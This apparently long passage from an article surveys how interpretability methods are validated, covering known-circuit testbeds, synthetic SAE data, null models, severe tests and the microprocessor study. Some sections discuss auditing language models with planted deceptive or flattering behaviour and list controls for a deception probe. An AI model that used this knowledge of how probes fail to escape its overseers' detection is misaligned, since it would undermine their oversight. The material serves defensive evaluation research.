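The strictly trained networks' weights look more natural than the compiled networks' weights. Gupta and colleagues used ACDC to reject components at various thresholds, replaced those components with averages, and measured the resulting accuracies. Across five tasks, the correlation with the accuracies of ordinarily trained networks was 0.80 for the strictly trained networks and 0.57 for the compiled ones.

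Probes, interventions and circuit discovery can all run on these models. But each model performs only one task and has too few features to show superposition, so Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs. They also consider the benchmark unsuitable for natural-language descriptions of what a component does. Since they assigned variables to whole heads, the answer key does not cover the parts inside a head. A later version of the training intervenes on many spare components together to discourage backups. This makes the answer key cleaner, but a test of mechanisms needs to include backups.

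### How circuit discovery scored

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on the 16 main models. Besides ACDC, they tried edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once, and a variant with integrated gradients, which averages the gradients over several points between two inputs. The other two were component-level and edge-level versions of subnetwork probing, which learns which parts of the model to keep.

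A randomly chosen AUROC from ACDC beat one from edge attribution patching 91% of the time and one from component-level subnetwork probing 74% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Against the integrated-gradients variant of edge attribution patching, ACDC's 55.5% was not statistically significant. An earlier comparison on a small number of tasks had found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equal, so the new models separate methods that the earlier tasks did not.

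Gupta and colleagues also count ACDC as significantly better than edge-level subnetwork probing (p = 0.028). This is weak evidence, because the figure was only 54% and they compared ten pairs of methods. They also found that the models have very small gradients, possibly because training continued until the models made no errors. The small gradients could explain why plain attribution patching did poorly, in which case its poor results are partly due to how the testbed was made.

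### Known and unknown circuits side by side

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, combine a network that has an answer key with four language models that don't. The known case is a network in the style of InterpBench, trained on the indirect-object task, and the others range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. For the known network they report AUROC over edges. For the others they measure faithfulness, which is how far a proposed circuit reproduces the behaviour of the whole model:

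f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the model's preference for the correct answer over the answer to an altered version of the input. C is the circuit with everything outside it replaced, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. If f is 1, the circuit has the same preference as the full model. One of the benchmark's two scores is the average distance between f and 1 over many circuit sizes, so 0 is best. The other score rewards circuits for the parts that help performance.

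These are some of the results of Mueller and colleagues on the indirect-object task:

| Method | Known circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2: distance (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
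| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| Random circuit | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The method with the best AUROC on the known circuit also does well on the real models, but the two rankings otherwise agree little. Exact edge patching, which swaps one edge at a time and measures the effect directly, did worse than random on the known circuit but best on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, and that measuring edges one at a time misses their joint effects. Information flow routes, which compare what one component writes with what the next reads, tied with a leading method on the known circuit but did about as poorly as random circuits on three of the four real models.

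These reversals are hard to interpret. The rankings could differ because AUROC scores the wiring while faithfulness scores the behaviour, or because the networks differ. Scoring the known network with both measures would help to separate these explanations. Results vary even among networks with known circuits. Plain attribution patching did badly on Gupta and colleagues' models, but scored between 0.73 and 0.78 on this one, depending on how Mueller and colleagues replaced the edges.

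The benchmark's second part asks whether a method can find a variable from a proposed algorithm, such as the carried 1 in two-digit addition. If a tester runs 17 + 25 but substitutes the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, a model that follows the algorithm should answer 32. Every method did poorly at finding the carry, and the results for Gemma-2 were at chance. Mueller and colleagues say that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that the methods couldn't find. If the model were a compiled adder, we would know which explanation was correct. Across the tasks in this part, a method that trains directions to match the proposed algorithm generally did best, while SAE features did no better than the raw activations.

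Later entrants improved on these baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects helped in the circuit part, and that non-linear methods brought substantial gains in the variable part. So some of the earlier low scores were probably due to the methods rather than the models.

### Activations built from a known dictionary

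None of these small networks packs thousands of concepts into a few hundred dimensions, as the artificial activations of SynthSAEBench do. To generate one activation, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first draw a random number g(i) for each feature *i*, with correlations between features. The feature fires if g(i) exceeds a threshold chosen to give it a set probability of firing. Its strength is then

c(i) = z(i) × max(0, μ(i) + σ(i)ε(i))

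where z(i) is 1 if the feature fires and 0 otherwise, μ(i) and σ(i) set its typical strength and spread, and ε(i) is random noise. After applying some rules about which features can fire together, they add everything up:

a = Σ c(i) d(i) + b

Each d(i) is a direction of length 1 and b is a fixed offset.

The standard version fits its 16,384 features into 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Of these features, 10,880 form 128 trees. A child can fire only if its parent does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and siblings can't fire together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the average length of the activations to that of a layer in Pythia-160m, a small language model.

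It helps to record which features fired, because different features can produce the same activation. For example, three features in two dimensions might have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the first fires with strength 3 and the second with strength 4, the activation is (3, 4). If only the third fires, with strength 5, the activation is also (3, 4). An SAE could reconstruct this activation perfectly but attribute it to the wrong features, and we could detect the mistake only by checking the generator's record.

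With that record, a tester can measure how closely each SAE direction matches a true one and how well its firing predicts the true feature's firing. The SAE in the recommended set-up can't recover the whole dictionary perfectly because it has only 4,096 directions, fewer than the number of true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made it narrow on purpose because they expect real models to have more features than any SAE has directions.

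Probes can run on this data too, but most other methods can't. The activations don't come from a network or lead to an output, so there is no circuit to discover, nothing to steer, and no final matrix to use for the logit lens. A popular way to score SAEs is to have a language model describe a direction from the texts that activate it. That won't work here, because there are no texts, and the features have no meanings to check a description against.

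The main unnatural assumption is that every feature is a direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that the correlations and hierarchies among features are simplified, and that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they overlap. They also warn of "unknown unknowns", things that happen in real networks but that no one has thought to simulate.

### Language models with a planted behaviour

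An auditor who cares about deception needs a testbed that can use language, such as a model organism. The developer of a model organism knows which behaviour the training examples taught, can measure how often the model shows it, and usually still has the original model, which lacks the behaviour, for comparison. Sometimes the developer also knows a rule that the answers should follow, as with the hidden decision rules in *Pando*. But because the weights come from ordinary training, nobody knows which components carry out the behaviour. The developer may not know what the model believes either, which was the difficulty with organisms trained to lie.

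All the methods introduced so far, including activation oracles and black-box questioning, can run on a model organism, but marking their answers is harder. If the model was trained to flatter the user and an oracle answers that the model "tries to be agreeable", a person or another language model has to decide whether that counts as correct. A circuit-discovery method will produce a diagram, but the tester has nothing to compare it with. The training is also unnatural, and side effects such as obvious traces or damage depend on how the developer planted the behaviour.

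### Which testbed fits which claim

The auditor with the deception probe has to include a testbed with planted behaviours, because nothing in the other testbeds could deceive anyone. To test a claim about mechanism, the auditor would need a compiled or strictly trained network, and would have to add a backup route because neither kind reliably has one.

| Claim | Compiled program | Network trained to follow an algorithm | Synthetic activations | Language model with a planted behaviour |
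|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Suitable, but very easy, because each variable has its own dimensions | Suitable for the program's variables | Best for concepts stored as directions | Suitable for properties the developer can label, such as whether a trigger is present |
| Used | Suitable, and some readable facts are idle | Best, because spare components have natural-looking weights | Unsuitable, because there is no output | Partly suitable: interventions can change the behaviour, but no key lists which ones should |
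| Mechanism | Best for exact wiring, with backups only if someone programs them | Suitable down to whole heads, but newer training discourages backups | Unsuitable | Unsuitable, because nobody knows the wiring |
| Absent | Only for parts of a small algorithm | Only for parts of a small algorithm | Only for features left out of the dictionary | Best, but limited to the kinds of behaviour that someone has planted |

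## Designing the test so that a bad method fails

In the earlier example with invented figures, a pass raised the auditor's confidence that a method was reliable from 50% to only 60%, because 6 in 10 unreliable methods also passed. A better-designed test can reduce the share of unreliable methods that pass. If that share fell to 1 in 10 and 9 in 10 reliable methods still passed, a pass would multiply the odds by 9, raising the auditor's confidence from 50% to 90%.

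### Severe tests

This idea comes from the philosophy of science. Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) he added that a successful prediction supports a theory only if it was risky, meaning that without the theory we would have expected it to fail. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, developed this into a condition on tests in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996). A claim passes a severe test if:

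1. the result agrees with the claim;
2. the test would very probably have given a result that agreed less well if the claim were false.

Popper denied that a theory becomes probable by surviving tests, while Mayo treats passing a severe test as good evidence for the specific claim tested. Mayo also avoids assigning probabilities to claims, so she would not use the odds above. On either view, a pass is worth little if a bad method would probably have passed too, so an auditor doesn't have to settle this dispute.

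The two-unit network was a severe test of the correlation method only because it contained an idle copy of B. If its designer had left that unit out, both methods would have scored perfectly.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example from physics. Researchers who simplify a model of a physical system usually require that the future values of the simplified variables be predictable from their current values. Replacing every state with zero meets this requirement perfectly, since zero is always followed by zero. It passed on 124 of 129 published chaotic systems and failed on the other five only because of a numerical error. A second requirement, that the simplified model preserve certain quantities chosen in advance, ruled it out on all 129.

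The second requirement could have been so strict that nothing passed, so the researchers also tried both requirements together on 24 systems with known answers. All 24 correct simplifications passed and all 72 empty ones failed. When a procedure had to estimate the simplifications from data, only 17 of 24 passed. A tester needs both correct and empty cases, because a test can't separate good methods from bad ones if every method passes or every method fails.

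### Fix the pass mark first

Suppose a tester gives a method 20 pairs of models. One model in each pair has a planted behaviour, and the method has to say which. The chance of a pass depends on the pass mark and on how good the method is:

| Method | Passes with 11 of 20 right | Passes with 15 of 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses (right 50% of the time) | 41% | 2% |
| Weak (right 60% of the time) | 76% | 13% |
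| Good (right 90% of the time) | over 99% | 99% |

The higher pass mark barely lowers the good method's chance of passing and rejects nearly all guessers. It rejects a smaller share of weak methods, so a tester who needs to exclude those would have to use more pairs.

These figures hold only if the tester sets the pass mark beforehand and tries the method once. If the tester tries ten versions of a method and reports the best, and all ten guess independently, the chance that at least one gets 15 right rises from 2% to 19%. Adjusting a method after seeing its result has a similar effect. On the two-unit network, the correlation method would have passed if someone had then raised its cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6, because the idle unit's correlation with the output was 0.58. It would still be a bad method, since it would report an idle copy of Unit 1, whose correlation with the output is 1.

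*Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in science done with generative AI, recommends fixing the criteria before anyone sees the outputs. It also recommends running negative controls (cases where the claimed effect is absent) through the whole analysis, including any selection of results. A tester who reports the best of ten versions would therefore also have to report the best of ten on the control.

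A control can also show that a test is easier than it looks. Suppose an activation oracle has to pick a model's hidden behaviour from 100 options and is right 90% of the time. If it picks the same option only 1% of the time for a control model without the behaviour, it is 90 times as likely to pick that option when the behaviour is present. But if the wording of the options gives the answer away, and the oracle picks that option 30% of the time for the control model, it is only 3 times as likely to pick it when the behaviour is present.

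### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotional content. The researchers had tested many places at once, so some would pass by chance. If 1,000 places each have a 5% chance of a false positive, about 50 will look significant. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of tests grows.

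Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a worse form of the same problem. They took BERT, an older language model from Google, replaced its weights with random numbers, and ran 300 film reviews through it. Without a correction for multiple tests, they found parts of the activations that correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, although the network had learned nothing. The usual correction would probably remove these correlations, but it would not rule out an effect that is larger than chance and also appears in a network with random weights.

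A random network of this kind is a null model, a case in which there is nothing to find. Méloux and colleagues recommend running the same method on the real network and on *B* null networks, and then calculating

p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 null networks score at least as well as the real one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 null networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, just under 0.05, so the test does not need many null networks.

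In one experiment, probes on every layer of a trained BERT predicted the sentiment of reviews far better than guessing. But none did significantly better than probes on 100 versions of the network with random weights. A network with random weights still turns each word into its own pattern of numbers, so a probe can learn which words tend to appear in positive reviews.

In a second experiment, probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, and only probes on the middle layers did better than probes on random networks. Méloux and colleagues warn against concluding that the other layers lack the information. Much of it is already present in the vectors that represent each word at the input, and it remains after passing through random layers. A probe that does no better than one on a random network can therefore support the claim that a concept is readable, but it gives no reason to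 think that the model computed it.

The third experiment had a clearer positive result. Probes on the small model Pythia-160m predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the null networks kept the trained word representations and randomised only the later layers. The word representations alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. The random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The gap at the last layer was far too large to be due to chance.

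### Strong and weak null models

The last two experiments used different null models because they were testing different things. Randomising everything tests whether training matters at all, while randomising everything except the word representations tests whether the later layers add anything to them. Méloux and colleagues also suggest shuffled labels, partly trained networks, random rotations of the activations, and networks with only one block randomised.

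The choice of null can decide the result. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested 141 hypotheses about models trained on biological data, and many signals that looked convincing against a weak null disappeared against a stronger one. The weakest null scrambled the model's representation of each gene. A stronger one swapped labels only between gene pairs that were active together to a similar degree, because genes that are active together tend to have similar representations whether or not one regulates the other. The strictest rule compared each result with the highest threshold set by any of the nulls.

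*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) compares two nulls for a direction that is supposed to affect a model's answers. One is a random direction with the same statistical profile as real activations, which tests whether any typical direction would have the effect. The other comes from repeating the whole fitting procedure with shuffled labels, which tests whether the procedure produces the effect by itself. The shuffled-label null was stricter, and only it separated real effects from artefacts.

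A method can also pass its null controls and still be wrong about much of what it reports. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tests a method that labels an SAE feature with a word if the feature fires mostly before that word, and more than four times as often as the word's overall frequency would predict. None of the 16 null features qualified for a label. But when strongly labelled features were removed from the model one at a time, only 45% affected the prediction of their own word significantly more than other predictions. The figure for matched control features was 0.5%, so the labels do carry information. Still, if an auditor had trusted these labels because every null failed, the removal test would have confirmed fewer than half of them. The nulls were also fairly easy to exclude, since even the closest imitation of a real feature kept little of its link to the word.

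### Good reconstruction without the right features

The pass mark and the controls help little if the score measures the wrong thing. On language models, researchers judge SAEs by proxies such as how well they reconstruct activations. The rationale is that an SAE can use only a few directions at a time, so it would be unlikely to reconstruct activations well with the wrong ones.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial activations. The true features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. As in SynthSAEBench, each activation was a sum of the features that fired, weighted by their strengths, but here the features fired independently of one another, with an average of 20 firing at once. Each SAE had exactly 3,200 directions and a target of 20 active at a time, matching the true numbers, which nobody knows for a real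 model.

They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average activation. For recovery, they matched each true feature to the SAE direction with the highest cosine similarity.

In one setting, every feature fired equally often. In the other, firing frequencies ranged from about 1 in 316,000 to 1 in 16, because features in real models also seem to differ widely in how often they fire. The four SAE designs differ mainly in how they limit the number of active directions. TopK fixes the number for each input, BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch, JumpReLU learns a firing threshold for each direction, and Matryoshka builds its dictionary in nested levels.

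| Design | Equal frequencies: explained variance | Equal frequencies: features recovered | Varied frequencies: explained variance | Varied frequencies: features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 0.67 | almost none | 0.71 | 7–9% |
| TopK | not stated | 99.9% | 0.71 | 43% |

With equal frequencies, BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features at a similarity above 0.8. With varied frequencies, TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others, but all four designs explained 71% of the variance, so the reconstruction score alone would not have distinguished them.

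The recovered features were almost all common ones. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, so an SAE can greatly reduce its error by learning only those. In a safety audit, it would probably miss a feature linked to a rare dangerous behaviour.

This testbed may be unusually crowded, with one active feature for every 5 dimensions, compared with about one for every 23 in SynthSAEBench. The near-perfect TopK result partly addresses this concern by showing that the features were recoverable when they fired equally often. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. They also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, where TopK again did best. With 100 active directions, its average best similarity to the true features was 0.83, against 0.38 to 0.50 for the others, while all four explained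 at least 84% of the variance.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result with a basic SAE on smaller artificial data. The SAE recovered the true features almost perfectly, but only within a narrow range of sparsity penalty settings. So SAEs can find the right features under some conditions, but an auditor can't tell from the reconstruction score whether those conditions hold.

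### Random baselines on a real model

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, where there is no answer key. An SAE has an encoder, which decides which directions are active for an input, and a decoder, which holds the directions. The researchers made three deliberately handicapped SAEs:

- In the **frozen decoder** version, the directions stay at their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
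- In the **soft-frozen decoder** version, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random start must stay at 0.8 or above.
- In the **frozen encoder** version, random weights determine what each direction responds to, and training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

If the usual scores measured whether an SAE had learned real features, ordinary SAEs should easily beat these versions. The researchers used four scores. The first was explained variance. The second measured how well a language model's description of a direction predicted when that direction would fire. The third, sparse probing, measured how well the single most useful direction identified a concept, such as a person's profession. The fourth measured causal editing, in which the researchers replaced SAE values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A successful edit would make the model place Paris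 in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

These are the results for BatchTopK at layer 12, averaged over three runs:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On the description test, the trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. In the probing test, some of the 73,728 directions will line up with almost any concept by chance, and the score comes from the best one. The dead salmon result arose in a similar way.

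Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result somewhat when they say that their baselines "match" trained SAEs, because no single baseline comes close on every score. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs scored significantly higher in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. But the gaps in probing and editing were often small, and a score only slightly above a baseline's is poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's features.

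The closest baseline, the soft-frozen SAE, is also less random than it sounds. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1). The SAE may therefore have learned rough versions of real features. Korznikov and colleagues also tested tighter limits. With a limit of 0.95, a direction could reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with a feature, yet probing fell just to 0.64 and editing to 0.68. The fully frozen decoder, which can't learn any directions, still reached 0.69 on probing.

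Frozen versions of TopK also scored close to the trained version on Gemma. These results don't establish Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that TopK succeeded on artificial data because the set-up was simple. If the scores don't distinguish learned directions from random ones, they can't show that TopK failed to learn the right features on Gemma. Settling that requires a better score.

One recommendation for new SAE designs is to train all three baselines on the same data with the same settings, using several random seeds, and to report the gap on each score separately instead of giving a single verdict.

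### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model but not the SAE. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some versions had their weights from before training. Others had random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones, either throughout the model or everywhere except the word representations. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so the same word produced a different input each time it appeared.

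They trained SAEs on each version and had a language model describe 100 directions per SAE. A language model then used each description to judge whether highlighted words in new texts activated its direction. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. For the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones.

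The noise control helps explain this. A random network still responds consistently to the same word, and natural text already has the kind of sparse structure that SAEs are designed to find. An SAE can therefore find that structure even if the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues found some evidence in toy models that random networks preserve this structure and also add to it.

Heap and colleagues did separate the trained models from the randomised ones with one measure, how widely each direction's activity was spread over different words. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if later layers handle more abstract ideas. It generally stayed low in the randomised models because most directions responded to only one or a few words.

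### The reply from defenders of SAEs

The first version of this paper, titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, led to a discussion on the forum LessWrong about how seriously to take such findings. Defenders of SAEs accepted the results but blamed the scoring. A direction that fires on one word is the easiest kind to describe, so an SAE full of such directions gets a high score. One commenter pointed out that all three examples for the random networks were of this kind. Another offered to bet that features from random networks would turn out much worse than those from trained ones.

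To support their view, commenters quoted a 2023 Anthropic study in which researchers trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights and found many single-word features but few others they could interpret. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones, though they caution that board games are very different from language.

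The published paper largely agrees with the defenders. Its new title identifies the metrics as the problem, and the paper explicitly states that SAEs may capture much more in trained models than in random ones. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their work as a critique of evaluation rather than a rejection of SAEs.

This reply defends SAEs against the charge that they find nothing real, but it also removes some of the evidence offered for them, since an auditor can no longer trust an SAE just because its features have good descriptions.

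Consistency between training runs could be one check on a method, but the evidence is mixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the SAEs' random starting weights, and found that they shared just 30% of their features. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, suggests that some of this disagreement may come from stopping training too early. On a small network trained to do arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, when the directions from different runs agreed no better than random ones. Agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and reached about 2.4 times the random level, which a tester who stopped when reconstruction levelled off would have missed.

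### Testing the scores themselves

Researchers can also test a score before they use it to judge a method. David Chanin, who helped to develop SynthSAEBench, did this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* for six scores from SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests. He ran three checks:

1. Does the score stay the same when someone repeats the test on the same SAE with a different random seed?
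2. Does it rise as an SAE trains, and can it tell different SAEs apart?
3. On artificial data, does it agree with the answer key?

Two scores, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, failed badly. Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is male. The tester removes the SAE directions most closely linked to gender and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation uses one probe for each of several professions. The tester removes the directions that matter most for one probe and measures how much more that probe's performance drops than the others'.

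Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation scores both fell as the SAEs trained when 500 directions were removed, as if an untrained SAE were better. Chanin also compared 35 SAEs trained on artificial data with a perfect one built from the data's true features. At its standard setting of 10 directions, spurious correlation removal ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the trained ones. With 500 directions, its scores had a correlation of −0.64 with how well the SAEs matched the true features, so better SAEs tended to score worse. For targeted probe perturbation at the standard setting, there was almost no correlation (−0.03).

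These correlations depend partly on the testbed. Across variations of the artificial data, the correlation for spurious correlation removal ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. But the fall during training happened on a real model, Gemma-2-2B, so the evidence against the two scores doesn't come only from artificial data.

Sparse probing did much better, with correlations of up to +0.87, but it distinguished poorly between high-scoring SAEs. On one version of the task, nearly every trained SAE scored over 99%, even though their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The most reliable score was a newer form of sparse probing that uses 113 data sets instead of 5, but it still ranked SAEs of similar design poorly.

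Korznikov and colleagues used the older form of sparse probing, on which the trained SAE and the frozen decoder differed by 0.03. Chanin estimates that two single runs of that test must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. Averaging over three runs makes smaller gaps detectable, but the test's imprecision may still explain some of the apparent match. Repeating the comparison with the newer form would be fairer.

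A score can separate SAEs cleanly without measuring what an auditor needs to know, which makes it hard to find a single good score. In Chanin's experiments, reconstruction error separated the SAEs more cleanly than any of the six scores did. But on the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs with good reconstruction had almost no correct features.

### Simple baselines, and a plan for the deception probe

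A null model shows what a method reports when there is nothing to find. A simple baseline is an easier method that might do the job just as well, and often does. Chanin cites a study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which probes built on SAE features did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations, including when data were scarce or labels were wrong. Another, by Wu and colleagues, found that SAE steering was less effective than prompting the model. Most of the white-box methods in *Pando* also failed to beat a simple baseline.

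Before running a test, the auditor with the deception probe can list ways a useless probe could score well and add a control for each. The auditor also writes down the pass mark, which should include a minimum lead over the best-scoring control. For each control that involves training a probe, the auditor repeats every choice made for the deception probe, such as which layer to use. The test will be severe only for the faults listed, so it helps to have someone else add to the list.

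| How a useless probe could score well | Control that would expose it |
|---|---|
| It responds to the wording of a reply, such as a denial of knowledge | Score the replies by wording alone, and include lies and honest replies with identical wording |
| It responds to the topic of the question | Use lies and honest replies on the same topics |
| It could fit almost any labels, because the auditor tried many layers and settings | Shuffle the training labels and repeat the whole search |
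| It learns from the words in the text, which any network would pass on | Train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights |
| It finds only lies that a reader would notice anyway | Have a language model judge the transcripts without access to activations |

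## What a failure shows, and whether passing is necessary

Suppose the auditor runs the test as planned and the method falls short of the pass mark. On the minimum-check view, this should be enough to reject the method. The argument has a well-known source in neuroscience. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, asked how anyone could expect their field's methods to work on a brain if the methods can't "deal with a simple processor". Applied to a testbed, the reasoning runs as follows:

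1. A method that is reliable on the target model can handle every difficulty the target model presents.
2. The testbed presents no difficulty that the target model lacks.
3. So a reliable method would find the testbed's known answer.
4. This method did not find it.
5. So this method is not reliable on the target model.

The argument is valid, but steps 2 and 4 can be false. Step 2 is false if the testbed breaks an assumption that the method needs and that real models satisfy. Compiled programs do this to SAEs because they contain nothing for an SAE to separate. Step 2 is also false if training damaged the testbed. Step 4 is false if the answer key describes the algorithm the designers intended but the network does something else. The compressed sorting program had this fault, so a method that correctly described how the program stored positions in the list would have lost marks against the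 original key.

With the invented figures from earlier, a failure lowered the probability that a method is reliable from 50% to 20%. If there is also a 30% chance that the testbed has a fault that makes every method fail, a reliable method fails 37% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) and an unreliable one 58% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4). A failure then lowers the probability only to 39%. If an auditor can rule out the fault, a failure lowers it to 20% again.

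### The microprocessor

Jonas and Kording used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. It has 3,510 transistors, and engineers understand it at every level, from individual transistors to the overall design. They treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours and studied the chip the way neuroscientists study an animal.

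In one experiment, Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in turn and checked whether three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of the other 385 stopped only one or two. They called this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that any program might use, yet a neuroscientist might label one of the 385 a Donkey Kong transistor.

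The other methods gave similarly mixed results. Some transistors switched at a rate that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but the five shown in the paper had no direct role in setting it. Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's, correctly showed that the chip's registers influence its accumulator (both are small stores for numbers in use). In Pitfall, however, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six components recovered the chip's clock and read-write signal, which are real but don't explain how the chip computes.

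Whether these results are failures depends on what they are used to claim. The lesion result is true as a claim about what the game uses, since the game doesn't start without that transistor, and wrong only as a claim about mechanism. Jonas and Kording set no numerical pass mark and instead compared the results with what an electrical engineering student knows about processors, which is a high standard for any single method.

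Ed Yong argued in *The Atlantic* that the differences between a chip and a brain should make the chip easier to understand. He was answering the usual objection that a chip is unlike a brain, which has a messier architecture, handles information and memory differently, and has a body. Jonas and Kording make the same point, noting that the chip has one type of transistor, no randomness and few modules, and that an experimenter can manipulate any part of it.

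This answer is good but incomplete, because a system can be simpler overall and still be harder for a particular method to analyse. Measuring what each unit responds to works best if units have specialised jobs. Jonas and Kording concede that brain areas are arguably more specialised than transistors, though they suspect that this apparent specialisation may be an illusion. They also recorded the chip only while it was starting a game. They write that they could have learned more from the lesions if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation, so the choice of task may explain some of the failure. They advise caution about generalising from processors to brains, but see little reason to expect the methods to do better on a brain.

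Experiments on a different testbed can do more to resolve this dispute than argument can. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, replaced the chip with a small neural network that an evolutionary algorithm had built to play Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. Silencing neuron 0 barely changed the score, but cutting only that neuron's connection to itself lowered the score more than cutting any other single connection. Silencing the neuron also removes that connection, so making one lesion at a time led to conflicting conclusions about the same component.

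Fakhar and Hilgetag then lesioned many combinations of components and calculated each component's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. It is the average change in the score when a component joins those already present, taken over the possible orders of joining. Suppose either of two units alone is enough to score 100 points. Removing just one changes nothing, so both look unimportant when lesioned one at a time. But whichever unit joins first adds 100 points and the other adds none, so each has a Shapley value of 50.

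By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important neuron in the network, mainly because of its connection to itself. The problem with single lesions therefore isn't limited to microprocessors. The study has no independent ground truth for checking the Shapley ranking, so the conflicting results for neuron 0 are stronger evidence. It also tested only lesions, so the other neuroscience methods may have failed because the testbed was a chip.

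### Saliency maps that ignore the model

A saliency map shades the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a classifier's decision. Nobody knows what the correct map is for an ordinary classifier, so in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether the map depends on the classifier at all. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. In the other, they trained a classifier on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A map that explains what the original classifier learned should change in both cases. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the check a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should meet.

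The simplest method maps the gradient, which is how much the classifier's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights always changes the map. Guided Backpropagation calculates gradients almost the same way, but sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network, which produces cleaner pictures.

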